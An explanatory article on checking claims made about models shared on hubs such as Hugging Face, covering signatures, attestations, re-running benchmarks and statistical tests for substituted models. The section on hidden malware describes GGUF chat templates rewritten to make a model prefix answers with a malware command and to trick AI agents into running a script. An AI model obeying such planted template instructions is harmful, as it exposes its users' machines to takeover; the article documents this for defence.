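# Detecting falsified claims in shared machine-learning models: accuracy, architecture, weights and dataset origins

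## What a shared model claims about itself and what a verifier can inspect

A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as a translation or a label. Its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers that a computer adjusted during training. Training is expensive, so people often reuse models that others have trained. They find these models on hubs, which are websites that store model files for anyone to download. Hugging Face, the largest hub, held about 2.9 million models in May 2026, according to RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026).

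A model's publisher, the person or organisation that releases it, makes claims about its accuracy, its architecture, the earlier model it came from and the data used to train it. Publishers get some of these claims wrong, and some publishers lie. The verifier is whoever tests the claims, whether a user, the hub hosting the model, a competition host or an auditor. In practice, the person downloading the model often has to check it. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks*, compared eight hubs and found that only Hugging Face accepted uploads from anyone without reviewing the uploader or the model.

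### The files in a model repository

A model on a hub is stored in a repository, a folder of files with a history of every change. The largest files hold the weights, which training software writes as named arrays of numbers called tensors. A mid-sized language model has several billion of these numbers, far too many for a person to read. A short text file, the configuration file, lists the type of network, the number of layers and their sizes. Training software usually writes this file too, but anybody with editing rights can change it by hand. To load the model, a program builds an empty network from the configuration file and fills it with the weights. Loading normally fails if a tensor has the wrong shape for its slot. Almost every model goes through this check, but it only establishes that the weights fit the network described in the configuration file.

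A language model also needs a tokenizer, the files that software uses to split text into pieces and give each piece a number. Some publishers add program code, usually because standard libraries do not yet support their network's design. A verifier should treat this code with care because it runs on the verifier's own machine and can alter the computation graph, the full list of operations that turn input into output. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, but Jiang and colleagues noted in 2022 that its scanner came from ordinary software security and that a model could still run arbitrary code on loading without warning the user.

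Most of the claims are in the model card, the publisher's description of the model's purpose, training data, results and limits. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a page of its documentation, explains that the card opens with a header in a fixed format, where the publisher can enter the licence, training datasets, scores and base model (the earlier model from which this one was made). Software fills in part of the header. Many training libraries add entries at upload, and for models made with Hugging Face's transformers library, the hub infers the task from the configuration file unless the publisher overrides it. The hub accepts much of the rest without checking it. Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, a lesson in its online course, gives the example of a French language model whose header names the Oscar dataset, so the hub lists the model as trained on Oscar.

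Similarly, the publisher names the base model in the base-model tag, and no one verifies that name. The hub can infer whether the shared model is a fine-tune (the base model trained further), an adapter (a small add-on to the base model's weights), a quantized copy (the same weights at lower numerical precision) or a merge (several models' weights combined).

Evaluation entries are small files of scores inside the repository. According to a guide by EvalEval, a research coalition on AI testing, both the model's author and outsiders can submit them, and each score carries a badge. In Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, a "verified" badge means that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with a standard testing tool, and a "community" badge marks a score that somebody has proposed but the repository's owner has not yet merged. A valid entry needs only the name of a benchmark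 (a standard test), the name of the task within it and a number.

### Six claims and two ways for each to be false

A verifier can draw up six claims to test from these files. Five are usually explicit. Few publishers state the sixth, that the model contains no implanted behaviour, but nearly every user assumes it. The main worry is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present.

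| Claim | False by mistake | False by design |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: these are the files the named publisher released | A volunteer re-uploads an old version under the current name | An attacker uploads altered weights under a name one letter away from a famous one |
| Accuracy: the model reaches a given score on a given benchmark | The publisher's script marks some wrong answers as right | The publisher trains the model on the test questions, or invents the score |
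| Architecture: the network has the stated design | The publisher copies a configuration file from a sister model and misses a field | The publisher renames the parts of a known design and presents it as new |
| Parentage: the model came from the stated base model, or from none | The publisher merges five models and lists four | The publisher fine-tunes a rival's model and announces one trained from scratch |
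| Training data: the stated datasets trained the model | The publisher lists the fine-tuning data without knowing what trained the base model | The publisher lists licensed data and leaves out pirated books |
| No implanted behaviour | The publisher fine-tunes a base model without knowing that it has a backdoor | The publisher plants the backdoor |

A test that exposes a false claim rarely shows whether the publisher lied or made a mistake, and accusers tend not to establish which. Researchers have studied accuracy claims most closely. Jiang and colleagues examined 53 object-detection models, 26 image classifiers and 160 sentiment-analysis models on Hugging Face, and found checkable claims in only 8, 4 and 136 of them, respectively. Some measured accuracies differed from the documented ones by more than 5%, including for models from large companies such as Meta. The team treated this as a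 security risk because tampering is harder to notice where documentation is already unreliable, but they had no evidence that any of the publishers had lied.

Smaller gaps are common. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 662 discussion threads on Hugging Face, quotes a user who could get only 66.64 from a model with a stated score of 68.4. A different prompt or version of the testing software could easily explain the difference.

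Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, studied 500 sentiment-analysis models, hardly any of which came with details of their test data. The team therefore ran the models on three datasets of its own choosing and compared the results with the published scores. Most models did worse, and the team concluded that about 88% of authors overstate their models' performance. The evidence does not support this, because a model whose score was reported honestly would also be expected to do worse on unfamiliar text, and the team acknowledges that the original score may come from some other dataset. The results are a good reason not to rely on a published score to predict performance on new data, but they do not show how many of the scores were false.

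### How much publishers document, and who corroborates it

Shared models often come with no claim to test. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of models on Hugging Face had a model card, and that the median card was about 238 words long. Kadasi and colleagues inspected 500 popular models and found that nearly 68% came with no information about training data and about 60% with no score.

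The most quoted figure on training data is that 14% of Hugging Face models (22,572 of 159,132) had a dataset tag in February 2023, which Pepe, Nardone and colleagues (2024) reported in *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?* Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) repeated the count for August 2025 in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*. The number of tagged models had grown sixfold to 136,890, but their share had halved to 7.1% of 1,922,385 models. A base-model tag was more common, at 29.6%.

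Tags understate how much publishers disclose about the training data of widely used models. Pepe and colleagues read the cards of 389 heavily downloaded models by hand and found some information on training data in 226 (58%), of which only 143 had the tag. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

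Scores are more common than dataset names, but a verifier can rarely compare a score with one reported by another party. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. The results cover 49,865 pairs of one model with one benchmark, and for 98.2% of these pairs only one party had reported a result. That party was often an outside evaluator rather than the model's developer.

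Repeating the measurement is also hard, because the settings are missing. The same team checked for a minimal set of fields needed to re-run a test, such as the temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's answers) and the maximum answer length. At least one field was missing from 96.5% of results. In the 180 pairs where both the developer and an outsider had reported a score, developers had filled in 0.0% of these fields and outsiders 16.6%. Of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, 94 had scores that differed by more than 5%. A missing setting does not show that a score is wrong, but without the settings a reader cannot tell whether scores differ because the tests were set up differently or because one was inflated.

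### Three levels of access

With query-only access, the verifier sends inputs to a model running on someone else's computer and reads the outputs, sometimes with the probability the model gave to each word. The verifier can re-run a benchmark or check whether the model can complete test questions from memory, but cannot see which weights produced the answers. The publisher could also swap the model between queries.

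Hubs usually let a verifier download a model's weights, which allows far more inspection. The verifier can compute each file's hash, a short value that changes if any byte changes, and compare the tensors with those of a suspected parent model. The verifier can also trace the computation graph and run the model a million times without the publisher knowing.

At the fullest level of access, a verifier also has the training records, which include the datasets, the training code, the random seeds and the weights saved during training. The verifier can then rerun part of the training and check whether it gives the recorded result. Only the publisher can supply these records, and few do. A dishonest publisher might also forge them, so the records need checking too.

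### Reading the result of a statistical check

A few checks are conclusive. For example, two files with different hashes cannot be identical. Most other checks produce a number, and the verifier has to decide how large it must be to count as evidence against the publisher.

Verifiers usually start with a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing is wrong. Suppose a verifier suspects that a model trained on a set of 100 test questions. The verifier paraphrases each question and records whether the model assigns a higher probability to the original or the paraphrase. Under the null hypothesis, the model never saw the questions, and each comparison is like a fair coin flip. The model favours the original wording in 60 pairs. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true, which for 60 or more heads in 100 flips is about 0.028.

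People often misread this p-value as a 2.8% chance that the publisher is innocent. It also assumes that a model that never saw the original questions is equally likely to favour an original or its paraphrase. If the originals are better written, such a model will favour them, and the p-value will be tiny without any cheating.

A verifier scores each model for signs of falsification and flags every model that scores above a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of honest models that are flagged. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but lets more falsified models through. To summarise the trade-off, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen falsified model scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

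When a check will be used to accuse someone of falsifying a model, its detection rate at a low false-positive rate matters more than its AUROC, because two checks with the same AUROC can have very different detection rates. Suppose one check scores half the falsified models above every honest model and cannot tell the other half from honest ones. Its AUROC is 0.75, and it catches half the falsified models with no false accusations. Another check, whose scores for honest and falsified models follow two overlapping bell curves, can have the same AUROC but catch only about 9% of falsified models at a false-positive rate of 1%.

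Checks of parentage also need a measure of how alike two lists of weights are. Cosine similarity is the common choice:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Correlation uses the same formula as cosine similarity, after subtracting each list's average from its entries. The difference matters when all the numbers are near a common value, as some kinds of weights are. The lists (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 because all their entries are close to 1, but their correlation is exactly zero. A cosine of 0.99 between two models' weights can therefore occur without copying, if weights of that kind are near the same value in most models.

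Even a well-built check goes wrong when falsified models are rare. Suppose that one in a thousand of Hugging Face's 2.9 million models has a false parentage claim (the rate is invented for the example), and that a check catches 90% of these with a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 2,610 of the 2,900 falsified models. It also flags 1% of the 2,897,100 honest ones, which is 28,971. Only about 8% of the flagged models are falsified, so a verifier who published the whole list would make eleven false accusations for every true one. In general, if a share $p$ of models is falsified, the check catches a share $d$ of them, and the false-positive rate is $f$, the share of flags that are correct is

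$$\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}$$

If one model in ten were falsified, a flag from the same check would be correct about 91% of the time. A flag is therefore stronger evidence when the verifier already had a specific reason to suspect that model than when it comes from a scan of the whole hub. Running a second check with the same error rates on the flagged models would cut the 28,971 false flags to about 290 and keep 2,349 of the true ones, provided its errors are independent of the first one's. Independence is hard to guarantee, because an unusual but honest training recipe that triggers the first check may well trigger the second.

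## Confirming that the model is the one its publisher released

Identity is the easiest of the six claims to check, because it only requires an exact comparison of files. The verifier compares the hash of the download, usually SHA-256, with the hash of the file the publisher released. If the hashes match, the files are the same, because nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

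The harder part is learning the right hash. A hash printed on the download page offers little protection, because an attacker who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too. A digital signature solves this problem. Only someone with the publisher's secret private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the publisher gives out.

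### Signing a model and checking the signature

The main tool for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Google and its partners released the first stable version in April 2025, and two months later Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, announced a standard format for the signatures. The process has five steps:

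1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, configuration file, tokenizer and any code.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a single list, the manifest, in a fixed layout so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest. The software saves the result as a separate signature file and leaves the model's own files untouched.
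4. After downloading the model, the verifier's software checks the signature and confirms that the signer is the one the verifier expected.
5. It hashes the downloaded files again and compares each hash with the manifest. One mismatch is enough for the check to fail.

A single signature over the whole list is safer than one per file. With separate signatures, an attacker could pair this year's weights with last year's configuration file, and both would pass. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, adds that someone who uses only some of the files can check only those against the list. It recommends repeating the check just before loading the model, because someone could alter the files after download.

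Step four depends on knowing whose key it is. A publisher can use an ordinary key or a company certificate, but Google recommends Sigstore, a set of free signing tools and services. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore ties the signature to that account and records it in a public log. The publisher has no long-lived key to guard, and anyone can search the log for signatures that an impostor has made in the publisher's name. When checking a Sigstore signature, the verifier has to state which account and login service the signer should have used, because an impostor's signature can also be valid.

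Adoption of model signing is still patchy. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF also lists Kaggle, Google's model hub, as having built-in signing, but describes that work as a prototype, in which the hub's software signs each model automatically during upload. Without a signature, a verifier can still compare the file's hash with that of the copy in the publisher's official account. This protects against a bad copy elsewhere, but not against someone who has broken into the official account.

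A hash mismatch does not prove tampering. The download may have been incomplete, or the publisher may have fixed a typo in the configuration file. Saving the same weights in a different format also changes the hash, which is one reason some architecture checks hash the computation graph instead.

Quantized copies are the hardest to verify, because quantization changes nearly every byte of the weights. According to Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation*, Hugging Face hosted more than 180,000 quantized models in January 2026, many of them redistributed by third parties. The original publisher's signature doesn't cover these files. CoSAI recommends that whoever quantizes a model sign the new version, but the verifier must then trust that party as well as the publisher. To avoid this, a verifier can download the signed original and quantize it themselves.

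### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature shows that whoever controlled a particular key or account signed a manifest listing exactly these bytes. In CoSAI's scheme, every claim ends with "as attested by identity A", whether it is that a model has a certain hash, came from a certain training process, or reached a certain score. The signature ties the claim to the signer, but the claim could still be false. For example, a publisher who trained a model on the test questions can validly sign the inflated score.

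A false claim is still more useful to a verifier if it is signed. The publisher cannot quietly edit it later or plausibly blame a third party, and anyone who discovers the lie can stop trusting that publisher's other claims.

The signature also doesn't show whether anyone altered the model before signing. Google, in arguing for signing, assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. If an insider alters the weights between the end of training and publication, the signature will cover the altered weights. CoSAI therefore recommends signing the model as soon as training ends and again at publication, so that a verifier can check whether the files changed in between.

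### Attaching other claims to the hash

An attestation is a signed statement, bound to a hash, about how somebody made or tested a file. In-toto, an open format for attestations, splits the statement into a subject, which is the file's name and hash, and a predicate, which is the claim. For example, the subject could be a weights file and the predicate a list of the datasets used to train it, each with its own hash. If someone attaches this attestation to another model, the hash in the subject won't match that model's file and the check fails. A model card has no such protection, since anyone can copy it into a new repository.

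*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) reports that publishers rarely bind their claims to files in this way. It proposes an admission gate, a program that examines each model before an organisation's systems may use it. The publisher would supply in-toto attestations about training, covering the data, code, software versions, settings, hardware and logs. A second set of claims would cover the release, including the file format, whether the model comes with its own code, the results of malware scans and the permissions the model needs to run.

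The gate first checks that the files are in a permitted format, and refuses to load formats that can run code when opened. It then verifies any signatures and attestations, and scans the files without running them. An organisation that already monitors running software can add its observations, such as an attempt by the model to contact an unknown server. The gate uses these results to allow, block or quarantine the model, and records the reasons.

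Most of the difficult cases would end in quarantine. In Tan and colleagues' worked example, a team downloads a model that has no signer's identity and is in a format that can run code on loading. The gate quarantines the model and lists what would get it released, such as a safer format or a signed record of origin. If the team then loads the model in an isolated environment and it starts unexpected programs, the gate blocks it.

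Tan and colleagues propose the gate but report no measurements of it. They plan to test how many kinds of attack trigger at least one rule, how much delay the gate adds and how often it stops harmless models. Whether anyone can use the gate may depend on how often it stops harmless models. If most publishers sign nothing, a strict gate will quarantine most harmless models, and staff will soon start approving them without proper checks. Tan and colleagues also accept that scanning files cannot reliably find a backdoor in the weights.

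### The fake privacy filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May security researchers found a fake version on Hugging Face, under the account name Open-OSS. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the fake version's model card was copied almost word for word from OpenAI's, including the link to the real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script from the repository. On Windows, this script installed a program that stole passwords and other private data.

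The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer concluded that these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns typical of automatically generated accounts, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. The names are good evidence that the likes were fake but weaker evidence that the downloads were, and nobody has established how many people ran the script.

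Popularity is easy to fake on other sites too. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, in late November 2026 a network of accounts gave one another about 340,000 stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to promote pages that led to malware.

A user who looked at the account name could have spotted the fake privacy filter, since OpenAI publishes under "openai". A signature check that required OpenAI's identity would also have rejected it, whether the attackers had left it unsigned or signed it themselves. The signature check only works if the user knows to expect a signature, and users can easily excuse a missing one when a publisher signs only some of its models.

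### The update that activated hidden malware

Checking the publisher's identity doesn't help when the publisher is the attacker. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026, which found five malicious ones. All five used GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers. A GGUF file contains the model's weights and a chat template, a short script that formats the conversation as text for the model.

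Two of the five, from an account called Mir2k, carried a program that would give an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. The program was in a part of the file that loading software ignores, so the models worked normally. On 26 November, days after the upload, the account replaced the chat template with one that contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command. That command would unpack and start the hidden program if the user copied and ran it. The other three repositories used their templates to trick AI agents into downloading and running a script.

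The five models were downloaded 2,428 times in total. Düzgün uses the word "victims" in the title but points out that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and in the Mir2k attack a user also had to run the command.

Suppose a company had reviewed a Mir2k model in the week of its upload and found the template harmless. If the company's software always fetched the latest version, it would have received the malicious template without another review. A verifier can prevent this by pinning the reviewed revision, which means recording that version's identifier or file hashes and refusing to load anything else. A signature would not have prevented this, because the same account published both versions and could have signed both.

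Pinning a model to a reviewed version also keeps anything the reviewer missed. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that copies downloaded before 26 November already contain the hidden program, though they lack the template that activates it. A reviewer could have found the program by comparing the file's length with the length implied by its header. The loader for Safetensors, a rival format, makes this comparison automatically and rejects any file with bytes left over.

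The reviewer also has to examine the file that will run. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that an attacker can set up a repository so that its web page displays a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one.

By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German report on the case, found one of the files still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models. KIberblick identified the file without downloading it by requesting only Ollama's manifest for the model and matching the SHA-256 hash to a known malicious file.

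### Models that a verifier can only query

Many people use a published model through a company that runs it for them, so they have no file to hash. The company has a motive to substitute a smaller or quantized model, which costs less to run. Unless special hardware attests to which weights are loaded, the verifier has to work from the model's answers. The verifier usually sends the same prompts to the suspect service and to a trusted reference copy, then tests the null hypothesis that the two sets of answers come from the same distribution.

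Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several such tests against a provider that wants to avoid detection. Asking the model for its name worked poorly. Models usually gave the right family and developer, but they gave the right size or quantization level less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction from the provider could often make them give a false name.

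Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise a model by its writing style. Earlier classifiers of this kind had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same family with about 80%. The new classifiers had the harder task of telling four models from their quantized copies. Across 32 combinations of model, quantization method and classifier, their accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing.

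A more sensitive test measures the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the reference answers $P$ and the suspect answers $Q$:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two answers from $P$, $y$ and $y'$ are two from $Q$, and $k$ counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If both services run the same model, answers from different services agree as often as answers from the same service, and the result is close to zero. To get a p-value, the verifier shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the original groups.

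On smaller models, this test caught fewer than 20% of quantized substitutes. It usually caught close to 5%, about what random flagging would catch at the 5% false-positive rate the team had set. The test did better on larger models, but lost power when the provider sent only a fifth of the requests to the quantized copy.

Mixing works so well for the provider because the squared MMD shrinks with the square of the substituted share. Suppose each answer is a single word, and the genuine model answers "heads" 70% of the time and the substitute 50%. The squared MMD between them is 0.08. If the provider uses the substitute for only a fifth of requests, "heads" comes up 66% of the time and the squared MMD falls to 0.0032, a twenty-fifth as large. However, the provider then saves only a fifth as much money.

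Cai and colleagues got stronger results from log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to each token. These reveal small numerical differences that rarely change the text. But four of the 11 providers that the team surveyed in March 2025 did not return log-probabilities, and a dishonest provider could stop returning them.

A newer test needs only text and costs very little. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, used five prompts that ask for a choice from a short list, such as a number or a colour. Models have stable and distinctive preferences in these choices. The verifier asks each question 50 times and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from the genuine model. A chi-squared test, a standard way to compare two sets of counts, gives a p-value $p_j$ for each of the $J$ questions, and the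 verifier combines them:

$$T=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_j\right)\right],\qquad p=\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan T$$

This formula lets one revealing question outweigh several uninformative ones. If four questions have a p-value of 0.5 and the fifth has 0.0001, the combined value is about 0.0005, whereas a plain average would be 0.4.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, substituting each one for each of the others, for a total of 240 substitutions. The average p-value was between 0.001 and 0.0001 for most pairs, and about 0.005 for the hardest. For the four models whose costs the team examined, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost 0.3 to 4.8 US cents per audit. However, none of the 240 substitutions replaced a model with a quantized copy of itself, which is the substitution that the classifiers failed to detect in 2025.

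Miao and colleagues found that the test could also reject a service running the right model if the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model) or the randomness settings had been changed. Because the test shows only that the service behaves differently from the reference, a verifier would need to rule out these other causes before accusing the provider of substitution, and may need the provider's help to do so.

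All of these tests also assume that the provider treats the verifier like any other customer. A provider that recognises a known benchmark question can send it to the genuine model and give everyone else a cheaper one. A dishonest provider can also recognise unusual questions. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that, for image classifiers, the more sensitive a query is to changes in the model, the easier it tends to be to recognise.

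## Re-running the evaluation behind a claimed accuracy

After confirming that the files are genuine, a verifier can test the claimed accuracy. Repeating the publisher's evaluation on the same questions shows whether the publisher reported the result correctly. Readers usually take the score to mean that the model will do about as well on questions it has never seen, and the verifier can check this by measuring accuracy on new questions of the same kind.

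If the publisher trained the model on the test questions, repeating the evaluation gives the same inflated score, and only fresh questions reveal the problem. But an honest score can also drop on fresh questions if they are harder. To check for this, the verifier can run several other models on both sets of questions. If their scores all drop about as much as the suspect model's, the new questions are probably harder. If only the suspect model's score drops that much, the verifier has a reason to investigate further.

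Both checks require running the model, so a publisher who keeps the weights secret would have to offer query access or a cryptographic proof of accuracy instead.

### Testing a claim on fresh questions

Suppose a model card claims 85% accuracy and the verifier writes 400 fresh questions. If the model's true accuracy is $p_0$, the number of correct answers out of $n$ follows a binomial distribution, the same one that describes the number of heads in $n$ flips of a biased coin:

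$$\text{mean}=np_0,\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\sqrt{np_0(1-p_0)}$$

On a 400-question test, a model with a true accuracy of 85% would average 340 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. The model being checked gets 316 right (79%), which is 24 fewer than expected, or about 3.4 standard deviations. A model that was really 85% accurate would do this badly less than once in a thousand tests, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

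This calculation treats 85% as the model's exact accuracy, but the publisher also measured it on a limited number of questions. If the publisher used 400 questions too, luck could have affected both scores, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points and the six-point gap is only 2.2 standard deviations. The correction hardly matters for a benchmark with thousands of questions. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. The verifier learns less from ten questions about the same paragraph than from ten about different paragraphs, because a model that misreads the one paragraph may get all ten wrong.

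The verifier should choose the number of questions before starting. To tell a true accuracy of $p_0$ from a lower one, $p_1$, the verifier needs about

$$n=\left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

questions. Here $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a false-positive rate of 5%, and $z_\beta$ is 1.282 for a 90% chance of catching an overstated claim. Telling 85% from 80% takes about 480 questions, and the verifier rejects the claim if the model gets fewer than about 82% of them right. With only 100 questions, the test would catch an 80% model about a third of the time, so passing such a small test says little in the publisher's favour. Smaller overstatements are much more expensive to detect: telling 85% from 83% takes nearly 2,900 questions.

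### Stopping the test early

Fresh questions can be expensive, especially if experts have to write them. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test in the 1940s that usually needs fewer. After each question, the verifier calculates how much more likely the results so far would be if the accuracy were $p_1$ rather than $p_0$. With $k$ correct answers out of $n$, this likelihood ratio is

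$$\Lambda_n=\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}$$

For 80% against 85%, each correct answer multiplies the ratio by about 0.94 and each wrong one by about 1.33. The verifier stops when the ratio crosses one of two bounds:

$$\text{reject the claim if }\Lambda_n\ge\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha},\qquad \text{accept it if }\Lambda_n\le\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With a false-positive rate $\alpha$ of 5% and a miss rate $\beta$ of 10%, the bounds are 18 and about 0.105. The test takes about 240 questions on average if the model's accuracy is 85% and about 260 if it is 80%, roughly half as many as the fixed test. It takes longer if the accuracy is between these values. At about 82.6%, the average is around 370 questions and some tests run past 480. A verifier with a limited budget should therefore set a maximum number of questions in advance.

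In the example above, the likelihood ratio after 316 correct answers out of 400 is about 150, far above the bound of 18. If the wrong answers had been evenly spread, the verifier could have stopped after about 230 questions. Many benchmarks group questions by subject, so the verifier needs to ask them in random order. Otherwise, a hard subject at the start could push the ratio over the bound even if the claimed accuracy is true.

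Wald's bounds remain valid when checked after every question, but an ordinary p-value does not. A verifier who recalculates the p-value after each answer and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will reject far more than 5% of honest claims.

### Comparing two runs on the same questions

When the verifier repeats the publisher's evaluation on the same questions, chance in which questions were chosen can't explain a difference between the two scores. With the same files, settings and software, they should nearly match, so even a two-point gap needs an explanation.

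If the publisher saved the model's individual answers, the verifier can use McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one run got right and the other got wrong. Suppose the verifier's score on 1,000 questions is three points lower than the publisher's. If 40 answers changed from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the imbalance is 4.2 standard deviations from an even split, and the runs probably differ in some systematic way. If 265 changed from right to wrong and 235 from wrong to right, the score gap is still three points, but the imbalance is only 1.3 standard deviations, which would be unsurprising if the model chose its answers partly at random.

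### Honest reasons for a gap

Before accusing a publisher, a verifier should rule out at least six innocent causes.

| Cause | Example | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt format | The publisher showed the model five solved examples and the verifier showed none | Use the publisher's exact prompt, and log the full text that reaches the model |
| Scoring code | A script looks for "Answer: B" and rejects "B is correct" | Score the same saved answers with both scripts and read those on which they disagree |
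| Decoding settings | A length limit cuts the model off before it reaches an answer | Match the length limit, temperature and other settings |
| Precision | Rounding errors change a word early in a long answer | Repeat the run at higher precision and on the publisher's type of hardware |
| Random seed | The model chooses its words partly at random | Repeat the run with several seeds and report the spread |
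| Choice of the best run | The publisher tested ten versions and reported the highest score | Ask for all ten scores, and test the released version on fresh questions |

The prompt can differ even when both sides think they used the same one. Many chat models receive a hidden line with the current date before the user's question. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) changed only that date, trying every day of 2024 on nine models and six benchmarks. The gap between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5 points on multiple-choice questions and 7.8 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where it reached 14.4 for one model. No date was consistently better than the others.

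These gaps are between the highest and lowest scores of a whole year, so scores on two ordinary days differ by much less. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the standard deviation across dates was only 0.78% of the average score. A hidden date could easily explain a one-point gap on such a test, but rarely a six-point gap. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date, or fixing it and reporting it with the results. A verifier who can only query the model may be unable to remove or fix it. For example, OpenAI's servers added the date for GPT-5.1, and scores varied by up to 4 points over one week.

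The software that runs the model also affects the results. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, ran three small models in five software setups on the same type of graphics card. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, without random sampling. Ollama's results differed significantly from those of the reference setup in 20 of 33 comparisons. For Llama 3.2 1B, the average difference was 5.5 points on a 100-point scale. LangChain differed by 4.9 points for the same model, although it used the same weights, and the team traced this difference to how LangChain handles prompts.

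Default settings caused further differences. Hugging Face's pipeline tool matched the reference exactly under greedy decoding, but differed significantly in 19 of 33 comparisons when each program used its own defaults. Some of these differences were tiny, but even a small gap can be statistically significant on a benchmark with thousands of questions. Changes were also small for Gemma 3 1B under greedy decoding, never more than one point on average. All three models had 1 to 1.5 billion weights, so the results may not apply to larger models.

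Identical weights can give different answers because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Graphics cards also round after each step, and they may add numbers in a different order depending on the hardware and on how many questions they process at once. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) documents this for greedy decoding in BF16, a common 16-bit format, and recommends 32-bit precision for anyone reporting a single greedy run.

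### One published score, several training runs

A random seed also affects training, for example by setting the order of the examples. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, surveyed popular fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face in October 2026. In a random sample of 200, 198 had a model card, and only three of those cards reported results from more than one training run. None of the cards among the 100 most downloaded models did. Across the whole survey, two cards disclosed that the released model was the best of three seeds.

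Choi and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large, an older language model, 59 times to detect made-up answers, changing only the seed to see how much the results varied. Most runs reached about 97% accuracy, but about one in five fell below the required level, and several were close to guessing. A verifier who retrains a model from its published recipe and gets a poor result may therefore have had an unlucky run. This doesn't excuse a gap between the claimed accuracy and the accuracy measured on the released weights, because those weights are fixed.

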